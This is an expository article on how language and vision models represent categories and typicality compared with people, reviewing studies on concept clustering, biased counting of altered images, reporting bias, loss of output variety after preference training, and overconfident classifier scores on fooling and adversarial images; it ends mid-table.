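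The strongest model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, was right for 73 percent of the everyday things with up to five common examples but only 61 percent of those with more than ten. Guessing would be right half the time. Sentence probability is an imperfect measure of typicality because it also depends on wording. In a related test, the models chose more accurately among all 187 everyday things than among 12 broad categories, partly because an example's name often contains the name of the thing, as in "Christmas fir".

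When asked to come up with their own examples, models listed at most about a quarter of those that came to people most readily. Some of the models' examples seem not to exist. Llama, for instance, extended the name of the real "red fir" to "red California fir".

### Agreement on boundaries

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of models with classic human data. They tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items in 34 categories from three 1970s studies, two of them by Rosch. They needed access to the models' representations, so they could not include the leading commercial systems. None of the models they tested is newer than early 2025.

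To test category boundaries, the team used a clustering program to sort each model's representations into as many groups as there were human categories. They measured how well those groups matched the human categories with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance-level overlap and 1 for a perfect match. Using each model's best layer, scores averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters that learned by filling in missing words, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size that learned by predicting the next word.

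Agreement on typicality was much weaker. Most of the next-word models had correlations below 0.2 with the human ratings. BERT-large reached 0.25 to 0.38, depending on the study. Word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, reached 0.35 to 0.44. Correlations for typicality tended to be even lower in the layers that separated the categories best.

The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper's figures don't fully agree. For the models' input layers, the main text gives an average boundary score of about 0.45, but a detailed list gives 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and values close to zero for the largest Llama models. If the list is right, those models' input layers hardly reflect human boundaries either. The paper also describes the typicality score as closeness to the category's name in one place and as closeness to the centre of a cluster in another.

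### Do models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues explain the weak typicality results by compression. They give each way of sorting items into groups a cost:

cost = I + β · D

D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. I is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is:

I = log₂ N − (1/N) · Σ n_c · log₂ n_c

for N items with n_c of them in group c. Two groups of four items give 3 − 2 = 1 bit, while eight groups of one give 3 bits. Fewer groups therefore lower I but usually raise D. The team set β to 1 and found that the models' clusters always cost less than the human categories. They conclude that training leads models to compress aggressively and lose fine distinctions, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these help with flexible reasoning.

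However, the comparison seems to favour the models by design. A list of human categories contains no distances, so the team presumably had to measure D for those categories in the models' representations. The clustering program looks for groups that make D small in that same space. Suppose four items lie at 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line in a model's representation. The program pairs 0 with 1 and 9 with 10, which gives a D of 0.25. If people pair 0 with 9 and 1 with 10, D is 20.25, although both groupings have the same I. The human categories would score worse even if they were perfectly compact in people's own representations, which we can't measure this way.

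Shani and colleagues also found no significant correlation across 13 models between the cost and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compression may still partly explain weak typicality, but the cost comparison is not good evidence that it does.

### Concepts from definitions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave language models up to 120 solved examples, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", followed by an arrow, and the model had to supply the word. Given 24 examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 supplied the right word for 89 percent of the everyday objects in the test.

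The team then took the model's activity at the arrow, just before the answer, as its representation of the concept. They used these representations to sort 962 concepts into 23 human categories, leaving out one concept at a time. Assigning each concept to the category with the nearest average was correct for 90.9 percent of concepts. A rule that compared each concept with every stored member was correct for 87.5 percent. Both rules work well on these representations, so the result doesn't show which one the model uses, if it uses either.

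The model's representations also captured some graded differences, such as how people rate animals by size or danger. Across 52 such scales, ratings predicted from the representations had a median correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings. The representations were less good at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. They predicted 52 percent of the choices, compared with a ceiling of about 68 percent set by disagreement between people.

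Several differences in method help explain why the two studies disagree. Shani and colleagues gave the models a single word, either alone or in a sentence like "This is a robin", while Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave them a definition and many examples of the task. Definitions often name a broader category, as in "a small songbird with a red breast", which would make sorting much easier. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also used an easier sorting task, because the nearest-average rule starts from the human categories and only has to place one more item, whereas a clustering program has to discover the boundaries. They also left out categories with fewer than ten members and concepts that belong to several categories.

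More importantly, they did not test typicality. A model could assign every bird to the right category with penguins at the centre and robins at the edge. The scales come closer to testing it, but knowing that a whale is large doesn't require knowing whether it is a typical mammal. The two studies are therefore compatible. With enough context, a language model's representations contain much of what people know about objects, but its representation of a bare word predicts typicality poorly. Running the typicality test on the representations from definitions would show how much of the disagreement comes from context.

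### What text leaves out

Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that the model failed most often on the odd-one-out task when people had chosen by color, followed by texture and shape. A person may group a lemon with a yellow raincoat, but text gives less reason to do so.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had two OpenAI models and two Google models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Six covered how much people experience something through a particular sense, such as experiencing a flower by smelling it, and five covered actions with parts of the body.

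For each scale and model, the team compared how closely the model agreed with individual people to how closely people agreed with one another. They then counted the cases with no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Kind of scale | All four models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
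| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 and Gemini trained on pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM trained on text alone. The models trained on pictures agreed more with people on vision-related scales. That fits the idea that pictures supply what text leaves out, but the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pictures. Ratings are also an indirect measure, because the models had to estimate what people experience and have no sense of smell themselves.

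Text carries some visual information. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3's representations to predict brain activity in three people looking at pictures of objects. The predictions were well above chance in much of the visual cortex. Representations derived from human similarity judgements explained more of the activity in the early visual areas than Llama 3's did. The language model's weakness in those areas matched its difficulty with color.

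### Do models agree with one another?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also compared 67 language models with one another. Two models' representations may have different numbers of dimensions, which rules out a direct comparison, so the team used representational similarity analysis. They calculated the similarity between every pair of concepts within each model, then correlated these similarities across models. Two models score as more similar if both place robins nearer to sparrows than to trucks, even if they encode robins differently.

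Models that supplied the right word more than 70 percent of the time had similar structures, while those below 50 percent differed from the good models and from one another. Models whose structures were closer to that of the large Llama 3 model also tended to do better on seven tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. This shows that strong models resemble Llama 3, which is itself strong, but other structures might also work.

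Two well-known hypotheses address why such agreement might occur. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed one of them, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which makes three claims. The first is that most details of a system have no effect far away from it, so a short summary can capture what does matter elsewhere, as temperature does for the motion of a gas's many molecules. The second is that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and the third is that many different learners will find roughly the same ones.

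Wentworth and David Lorell have proved a result that supports the last claim under certain conditions. Suppose two learners make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. The first learner's variable, A, can be worked out from either set alone:

A = f(X₁) = g(X₂)

The second learner's variable, B, accounts for everything the two sets have in common, so the sets are independent given B. B then determines A, because f(X₁) and g(X₂) are always equal, and they can be both equal and independent given B only if neither varies once B is fixed. For example, X₁ and X₂ might be two long series of tosses of the same biased coin. Either series is enough to estimate the bias almost exactly, so any variable that accounts for what the series have in common must contain the bias, at least approximately.

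This is a strong reason to expect agreement about some concepts. But the proof assumes that both learners already make the same predictions about the same observations, and it doesn't show that "bird" or "vegetable" meets its conditions. Evidence from trained networks is more indirect. For instance, image networks with different designs develop similar edge detectors, but edges are much simpler than birds.

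In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with pictures and text as different shadows of the same world. One of their arguments is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a single task, so capable models have fewer ways to differ.

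They also give a mathematical argument. Certain training methods teach a model to represent two things as similar if they occur together more often than chance:

similarity(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))] + constant

If a and b each occur in a tenth of situations and occur together in a twentieth, the logarithm is log 5, or about 1.6. In an ideal case, this value is the same whether a model learns about the situations from photographs or from descriptions, so both kinds of model end up with the same similarities. The argument holds only if each photograph and each description captures the situation completely, and a description that leaves out the color of a raincoat, for example, does not.

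Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared language models' representations of captions with image networks' representations of the matching pictures, scoring similarity by the share of nearest neighbours the two had in common. Better language models' representations were more similar to the image networks'. However, the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates strong agreement with some noise, or poor agreement.

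Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate between different models' representations of text without showing it any matching pairs. This could hardly work unless the models arranged texts in similar ways. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues pointed out that some measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. They estimated this effect by shuffling how items were matched between the two networks, then corrected for it. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but the similarity in which items were close neighbours remained. Two models might therefore both place sparrows near robins but differ in how they place birds relative to vehicles.

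### Agreement through the world or through the data

Models can also agree because they learned from the same data. The four classifiers that mistook feeders for hummingbirds had all trained on ImageNet, and nothing about birds in general would have led them to make that mistake.

Language models have a similar problem on a larger scale, because most of them train on text from the web. The 67 models that Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared were also all transformers trained to predict the next token. Agreement among them could come from the world, their shared text or their shared design.

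If shared data is the cause, models should have the same gaps as the data. Text-trained models represent color weakly, and models match people better on visual scales after training on pictures. Both findings fit this prediction. Shani and colleagues found another sign of it when they translated their items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Larger models matched the human categories better in these languages, although size made no clear difference in English. The team suggests that only the larger models had seen enough text in the other languages.

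Shared training can even make a model's ratings agree more across languages than people's do. Gupta and colleagues found this with GPT-4o-mini for most pairs of languages. For musical instruments, the median correlation between two languages was 0.81 for the model and 0.41 for people. The same weights produced all of the model's ratings, and much of its training text was in English, so it may have applied some habits of English speakers to the other languages.

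Agreement between language models and image networks is harder to explain by shared data, because the language models learned from words and the image networks from pixels. The predictions of brain activity are also harder to explain this way. Both results suggest that part of the structure comes from the world that people write about and photograph. But text also contains people's own categories. Writers use the word "bird" for both robins and penguins, so a language model can learn that grouping without discovering it independently, and its agreement with people about birds comes partly from the text it was trained on.

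A stronger test would be to train models on separate collections of data about the same world and check whether they agree on cases that neither collection covers well. Even separate collections may share a bias, because people choose what to write about and photograph, and they often choose typical things. If penguins are rare in both text and photographs, a language model and an image network trained separately on them could both learn a concept of birds that fits robins better than penguins.

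## When does the typical case override the case at hand?

A model can share people's concept of a dog and still misjudge a particular dog. Dogs usually have four legs, so a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without counting, and nobody would notice on ordinary photographs. To test whether the model is counting the legs, researchers need pictures in which the usual answer is wrong.

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a collection of altered pictures and tested five vision-language models on them: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures, but their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05 percent.

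### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

For the animal test, the team had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add a leg to each. They checked the results by eye and kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, removed stars from flags, took single pieces off chessboards and added rows to game boards. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", and counted how often a model gave the number that would normally be right.

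| What the models counted | Correct (%) | Usual or expected number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of an animal | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Parts of a logo | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Stars or stripes on a flag | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Pieces on a chessboard | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Rows or columns of a game board | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Shapes in the odd cell of a grid | 22.44 | 43.45 |

Accuracy was 1.01 percent for birds and 2.50 percent for mammals. The average across all seven tasks was 17.05 percent, but it falls to about 11.4 percent without the yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing would be right half the time. The models answered 78 percent of the questions about famous illusions correctly, but only 24 percent of those about versions altered to reverse the answer.

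The grids are a useful comparison because the team invented them, so no model could have memorised the right numbers from the web. The number of circles or tally marks in each cell followed a pattern across the grid, except in one cell. For that cell, the models often gave the number that would fit the pattern in the neighbouring cells, which shows that a picture can itself create an expectation.

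### Poor sight or strong expectation?

A model might answer "four" because it doesn't detect the fifth leg, or because it detects the leg but gives more weight to its expectation of four. Vo and colleagues changed the pictures and the questions to see which explanation fits.

| Change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the background | 17.05 | 38.14 |
| Ask the model to check its answer | 17.05 | 19.75 |
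| Tell it to use only what is visible | 17.05 | 18.92 |
| Write the subject's name above the picture | 17.05 | 12.56 |
| Put the name in the question (two models) | 18.42 | 13.67 |

Adding a name such as "Adidas" leaves the stripes as visible as before, so expectation probably explains the lower accuracy. The effect of removing the background is harder to interpret. Removing it makes the subject less recognisable, which should weaken the expectation, but cropping the animal pictures to the legs may also have made the legs easier to see.

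The remaining errors suggest that the models also count badly. With the background gone, the usual answers fell from 76 to 35 percent of all answers, but other wrong answers rose from 7 to about 27 percent. A test with o4-mini showed this more clearly. The team gave it two labelled examples, one of a five-legged animal, and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the usual number only 13 percent of the time, down from 97 percent, but it was right only 8 percent of the time. The same help improved GPT-4.1 much more, raising its accuracy from 10 to 61 percent.

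The team trained a probe on activity in the picture-processing part of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that was not one of the original five. The probe could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26 percent of the time, but the complete model answered "four" for 99.43 percent of the five-legged ones. This suggests that information about the extra leg was available and the model didn't use it. However, an image generator had edited only the five-legged pictures, so the probe may have picked up traces of the editing. The model was also right only 66 percent of the time when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar subject to mislead it.

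Training a model to locate things helps more than making it larger. Molmo-72B, an open model that can mark the position of each object it counts, was right about 90 percent of the animals when it did so. Moondream, with only 2 billion parameters, reached 74 percent. The larger versions of two ordinary open models gave the usual answer more often than the smaller ones. It therefore seems that both explanations are partly right, and that a model that counts poorly is more likely to give the usual answer.

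### Do newer models still do this?

Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which averaged 30.72 percent, and Grok-4, which averaged 17.71 percent. Most of GPT-5's improvement came from chessboards, where it scored 85 percent, but it still scored under 5 percent on animal legs.

In two collections of test pictures, models often miscounted when a picture was altered to show an unusual number of things. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 models averaged 91.6 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on altered ones, while people remained close to perfect. The models did better when the prompt warned them that the count might be unusual, or when they could reason before answering. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports 15.1 percent accuracy for GPT-5 and 19.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 on altered counting pictures, and most of the wrong answers were the usual number. The two papers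 used different pictures, so their scores don't form a trend.

Both of those models are from 2025, and some newer ones may do far better. AnotherWrapper (2026), a price-comparison site, lists ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6 percent on a test that appears to be Vo's. If a primary source confirms that figure, the fault is much less general than the 2025 results suggest.

Better perception alone might not stop models from favouring the typical case, though. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) gave 14 models finished boards from four simple games and asked them who had won. The prompt stated either the ordinary rule or its reverse, under which, for example, three in a row loses at noughts and crosses. Both versions used the same boards, so the models had the same things to detect. Accuracy averaged 67.1 percent under the ordinary rules and 52.5 percent under the reversed ones, little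 better than choosing one of the two players at random. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.0 to 76.4 percent, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the reversed rules.

Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented words "KAP" and "POM". The gap nearly closed, to 65.4 against 63.1 percent. When the prompt added that KAP means a favourable outcome, accuracy under the reversed rules fell back to 53.5 percent. The idea of winning was apparently enough to make the models revert to the familiar rule. The gap also appeared when Alam typed the boards out as text, so it doesn't depend on pictures.

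### What people leave unsaid

An expectation learned from text may be wrong even about ordinary cases. People tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows, which researchers call reporting bias. Few people write "yellow banana", but a green one may be worth a remark. For a given object,

p(colour in text) ∝ p(colour in the world) × p(writer mentions it, given the colour)

Suppose 95 percent of bananas are yellow and 5 percent are green, and writers mention the colour of 2 percent of the yellow ones and 40 percent of the green ones. Yellow bananas with a stated colour would then make up 1.9 percent of all bananas, and green ones 2 percent, so slightly more than half of the bananas with a stated colour would be green. A model that learned only from these counts would wrongly treat green as the typical colour of a banana.

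*The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared language models' predictions about the colours of objects with text and with people's judgements. The predictions matched the text more closely than people's judgements. The models exaggerated the bias in the text by an average of 5.23 percent for objects with one typical colour and 6.26 percent for objects with several. For objects that can be almost any colour, they reduced it by 0.21 percent.

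Larger models have narrowed this gap. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that PaLM and GPT-3 were significantly better than smaller models at naming an object's typical colour, and closer to people's judgements. This may be because larger models make better use of general statements in text, such as that bananas are yellow, but the study didn't establish the reason.

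Pictures should also help, since a photograph of a banana shows its colour whether or not anyone would mention it. But as with the five-legged dog, a model's knowledge of the typical object can override what the picture shows. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that when computer-drawn objects each appeared in the same 957 colours, the names models gave to the colours shifted significantly with the object. Knowing what an object is can also change how its colour looks to people.

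Models defaulted to four legs so strongly that they failed to count an animal's fifth. Reporting bias is unlikely to explain these errors, because models that copied what writers choose to mention would overestimate how common three-legged dogs are.

### How raters' tastes narrow a model's answers

In preference training, a form of fine-tuning, people compare a language model's possible answers to a prompt, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes models repetitive because raters favour familiar text. The paper's example is a chatbot that tells the same joke about coffee each time someone asks for a joke.

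*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding that raters tend to prefer the answer to which an untuned model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. More data won't remove a preference that the raters really have, because even a perfect estimate of their preferences would include it.

A short calculation shows how a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose the raters' score for an answer y is

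score(y) = quality(y) + α · log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of y before preference training and α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. A common form of training looks for high scores but adds a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original probabilities. The best solution is

p_new(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(quality(y)/β)

If α is zero and all the answers are equally good, their probabilities don't change. But suppose α is four times β, and four equally good jokes have original probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each probability is raised to the fifth power and rescaled, which gives about 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.001. The model now tells the first joke about four times out of five, although no rater thought it was funnier.

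Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no further training. The user asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, then picks among them at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." VentureBeat's *Researchers find adding this one simple sentence to prompts makes AI models* reports substantial gains in variety with GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

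It is less clear that the probabilities matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with one that simply asked for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers, and Verbalized Sampling covered 77.6 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 percent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking for a list, since having one joke already in the list makes a model more likely to write a different one next.

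Raters' tastes may not be the only cause of the loss of variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the loss to training models to follow instructions. After this training, a model may describe a spread of opinions reasonably well but put nearly all its probability on one of them when it has to give a single answer. Not every kind of further training narrows the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models fine-tuned on example answers could end up less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

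### The average and the ideal

The first example that comes to mind is not always the most common one. In a 2020 study by Adam Bear and colleagues, some people gave the first number they thought of for quantities such as hours of television watched in a day, while others estimated the average and the ideal. The first numbers tended to differ from the average in the direction of the ideal, so people seem to draw on both how things are and how they should be.

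In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 the same kinds of question. Its first number was on the ideal side of its own average for 24 of 36 quantities, more than chance would predict. By the same measure, 29 of 40 quantities were on the ideal side in the averages they list for people, but the individual answers look very different.

| Quantity | Who answered | Average | Ideal | First number |
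|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | People | 3.38 | 1.63 | 2.87 |
| | GPT-4 | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 |
| Minutes on social media a day | People | 60.57 | 35.40 | 59.10 |
| | GPT-4 | 144.1 | 30.0 | 3.05 |
| Calories a day | People | 2,225.91 | 1,900.00 | 1,859.24 |
| | GPT-4 | 2,400.0 | 2,000.0 | 3.7 |

Many of GPT-4's first numbers were close to 3 whatever the question. For most of these quantities the ideal is below the average, so a small number often falls on the ideal side of the average by accident. A program that always answered 3 would have landed on the ideal side for 26 of the 36 quantities, two more than GPT-4 did. The size of GPT-4's shifts also did not correlate with the size of people's shifts (−0.02). This experiment is therefore weak evidence that an ideal influenced the model.

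A second experiment avoids most of this problem. The team invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, each with a grade. The hours were drawn from a bell curve centred on 45. In one version, the team told GPT-4 that glubbing was healthy and gave longer hours better grades, while in another they gave shorter hours better grades. GPT-4's estimates of the average stayed close to the true one, but the first number it gave averaged 46.7 hours when more was better and 36.5 when less was better. Random grades produced no significant shift. The ideal clearly affected the answer, though much more strongly when less was better.

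The third experiment tested typicality itself. GPT-4 rated how well short descriptions, such as one of a bored but competent teacher, fit an average, an ideal and a prototypical high-school teacher. For 39 of 46 descriptions, the prototype rating was on the ideal side of the average rating. These shifts had a correlation of 0.33 with people's, so GPT-4 resembled people more closely here. However, in six of the eight categories, the mean prototype rating was higher than the means of both other ratings. Part of the result could therefore come from a tendency to give higher scores on the prototype questions, one of which asked for a "good example".

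The published version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pull in areas such as public health and economic trends. If it holds for current models, how often something occurs in the training data won't be enough to predict which example a model offers.

### When is the usual answer the right one?

Relying on the typical case is often good reasoning. By Bayes' rule,

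odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the view would be if the animal had five legs instead of four. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows a dog with five legs. If a blurred glimpse is 100 times more likely with five legs, the odds are still 100 to 1 in favour of four, and "four" is the right answer. If a clear view is a million times more likely with five, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of five.

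People also tend to rely more on what they expect to see when they have less time to look. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people some of their animal pictures for a limited time. Those who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50 percent of the time and gave the usual number 34 percent of the time. Those who had two seconds were right 93.75 percent of the time and gave the usual number 5 percent of the time.

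For a model that counts poorly, answering "four" may be the best policy on ordinary photographs. It becomes a mistake when the model could easily get better evidence. o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging pictures but used them on only 30 percent of the questions. It answered 52 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 25 percent overall, though it may have used the tools on questions better suited to them.

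The purpose of the question matters too. If one part in 1,000 from a factory is faulty, a system that calls every part sound is right 99.9 percent of the time but finds no faults. The same concern applies to medical pictures, which doctors often examine to find abnormalities. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 answered correctly for 31.5 percent of the altered medical pictures and gave the expected answer instead for 66.3 percent. It answered correctly for 85.1 percent of the altered industrial pictures.

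A typical answer can also be the best guess for each person but misrepresent the group when it is given every time. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer tea and 40 percent prefer coffee. Guessing "tea" for everyone is right 60 percent of the time, while guessing in proportion to the preferences is right only 52 percent of the time. But a researcher who asks a model to play 100 survey respondents needs about 40 of them to choose coffee. Similarly, an exercise figure skewed towards the ideal may suit someone who wants advice, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how much people actually exercise.

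## Why do atypical inputs sometimes get the highest scores?

Although models often default to the typical case, the inputs that a classifier scores highest may be atypical. A high score for "bird" means that an input clearly belongs with the birds rather than with the classifier's other categories, but the input may not be a typical bird. Even a classifier that makes the best possible guesses can give its highest scores to atypical inputs.

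Suppose cases differ in a single number, x, and come from two equally common categories. Each category follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the curves are centred at −1 and +1. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(second category | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

The table compares this probability with how common such cases are in the second category.

| x | Probability of the second category | Frequency compared with the centre (x = 1) |
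|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 88% | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.0003 |

Cases from the second category are about 3,000 times rarer at x = 5 than at the category's centre. The classifier is still right to give the cases at x = 5 a higher probability of belonging to the second category, because the first category produces them even more rarely.

This holds only if every case comes from one of the two categories. Suppose one case in 1,000 comes from neither, and could be anywhere between −10 and 10. The probability of the second category is still 88 percent at x = 1, but it falls to 57 percent at x = 5 and about 1.5 percent at x = 6. An ordinary classifier has no "neither" option, so its probabilities for the classes it was trained on must add up to 100 percent.

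### Peak shift and caricature

Animals show a milder version of this effect. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres, but not at a light of a slightly longer wavelength. When he tested them on many wavelengths, they pecked most at about 540, which is further from the unrewarded light than the rewarded light was. Psychologists call this peak shift.

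In the 1930s, Kenneth Spence had already suggested a mechanism in which reward creates a tendency to respond, non-reward creates a tendency not to respond, and both spread to similar stimuli. The animal's response depends on the difference between the two. If the tendencies have the shape of the bell curves above, the difference is greatest at about x = 1.2 and almost zero by x = 5. The stimulus the pigeon responds to most is therefore only a little way from the rewarded one, whereas the classifier's confidence keeps rising as x increases.

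Caricature may work in a similar way. A caricature exaggerates how a face differs from the average face, which makes it less like the faces people might confuse it with. Gillian Rhodes and colleagues found in 1987 that people recognised caricatured line drawings of familiar faces faster than accurate ones.

### Certainty about unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched directly for images with the highest scores. Their program altered images at random and kept the highest-scoring one so far for each class. With a small network that classified handwritten digits, the program needed fewer than 50 rounds to find images that looked nothing like digits but scored at least 99.99 percent.

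They also tested AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. When the program built images from regular patterns, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes reached 88 percent, about the same as for real photographs. When it altered pixels independently, the median was 22 percent, but images for 45 classes still scored 99 percent or more.

Many of the patterned images contained visual features of the class AlexNet assigned them. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Erasing some of the repeated elements often lowered the score slightly, so the extra copies had helped raise it. AlexNet's concept of a baseball apparently consisted largely of features that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 classes, and those features hardly needed to form a ball.

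Both networks are long obsolete, so these percentages say little about current models. The explanation has lasted better. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general result for networks whose units output zero when their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and computes a plain weighted sum in each. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, it eventually reaches a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score for class k is

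score_k = α · (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gap between the top two scores grows in proportion to α, so in almost every direction the confidence approaches 100 percent, much as it did in the example with two bell curves. The proof doesn't directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a maximum.

Not every classifier behaves this way. In a radial basis function network, each score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training cases. An input far from all of them gets scores near zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. The exemplar rule from psychology also adds up similarities, but it lacks this safeguard because dividing one total by another removes their absolute size.

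Training can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, altered them to provoke high confidence, and trained the network to give every class the same probability on those images. Confidence fell on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class, like the "neither" option above, and proves that this keeps confidence from growing without limit far from the data.

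However, a guarantee about distant inputs doesn't rule out every fooling image. Nguyen and colleagues had also retrained the network with an extra class of images that had fooled it. On ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88 to 12 percent. On digits, the program still found new images that scored 99.99 percent after 15 rounds of retraining.

### Images made to excite one unit

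A similar search can target a single unit inside a network. Researchers start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient, as in training, but they change the pixels instead of the weights until the unit is as active as possible. They hope the resulting image shows what the unit detects.

An image optimised only to get the highest score usually shows nothing recognisable. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) includes an image that a network classified as a bell pepper but that people see as fine-grained noise. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking images. However, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that some of what people recognise may then come from the constraints.

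Real photographs are often more informative than synthesised images about what excites part of a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people saw images that strongly excited part of a network, then chose which of two new pictures would also excite it. They were right 92 percent of the time after seeing photographs and 82 percent after seeing synthesised images. Guessing would be right half the time, so the synthesised images did help.

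*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network processes these synthesised images as it processes photographs. In the first two thirds of the network's layers, images synthesised for a class produced activity no more similar to that of real photographs of the class than photographs of other classes did. The team also rewired a network so that the synthesis method produced the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

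Geirhos and colleagues then proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest usually gives little information about its values elsewhere. Two units could respond most strongly to the same image but respond differently to every photograph. They recommend using synthesised images alongside real examples to suggest ideas about a unit, but not to confirm them. Researchers still use and refine the method, now often with diffusion models to keep the images natural. At best, a synthesised image shows an extreme of what a unit responds to, which may be very different from the inputs that usually activate it.

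### Patterns that people can't see

A network may also give a high score to the wrong class after a change to a picture that is too small for people to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed that these changes can carry real information about that class rather than meaningless noise.

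Researchers altered each training photograph slightly until a trained network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The table gives the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

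| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
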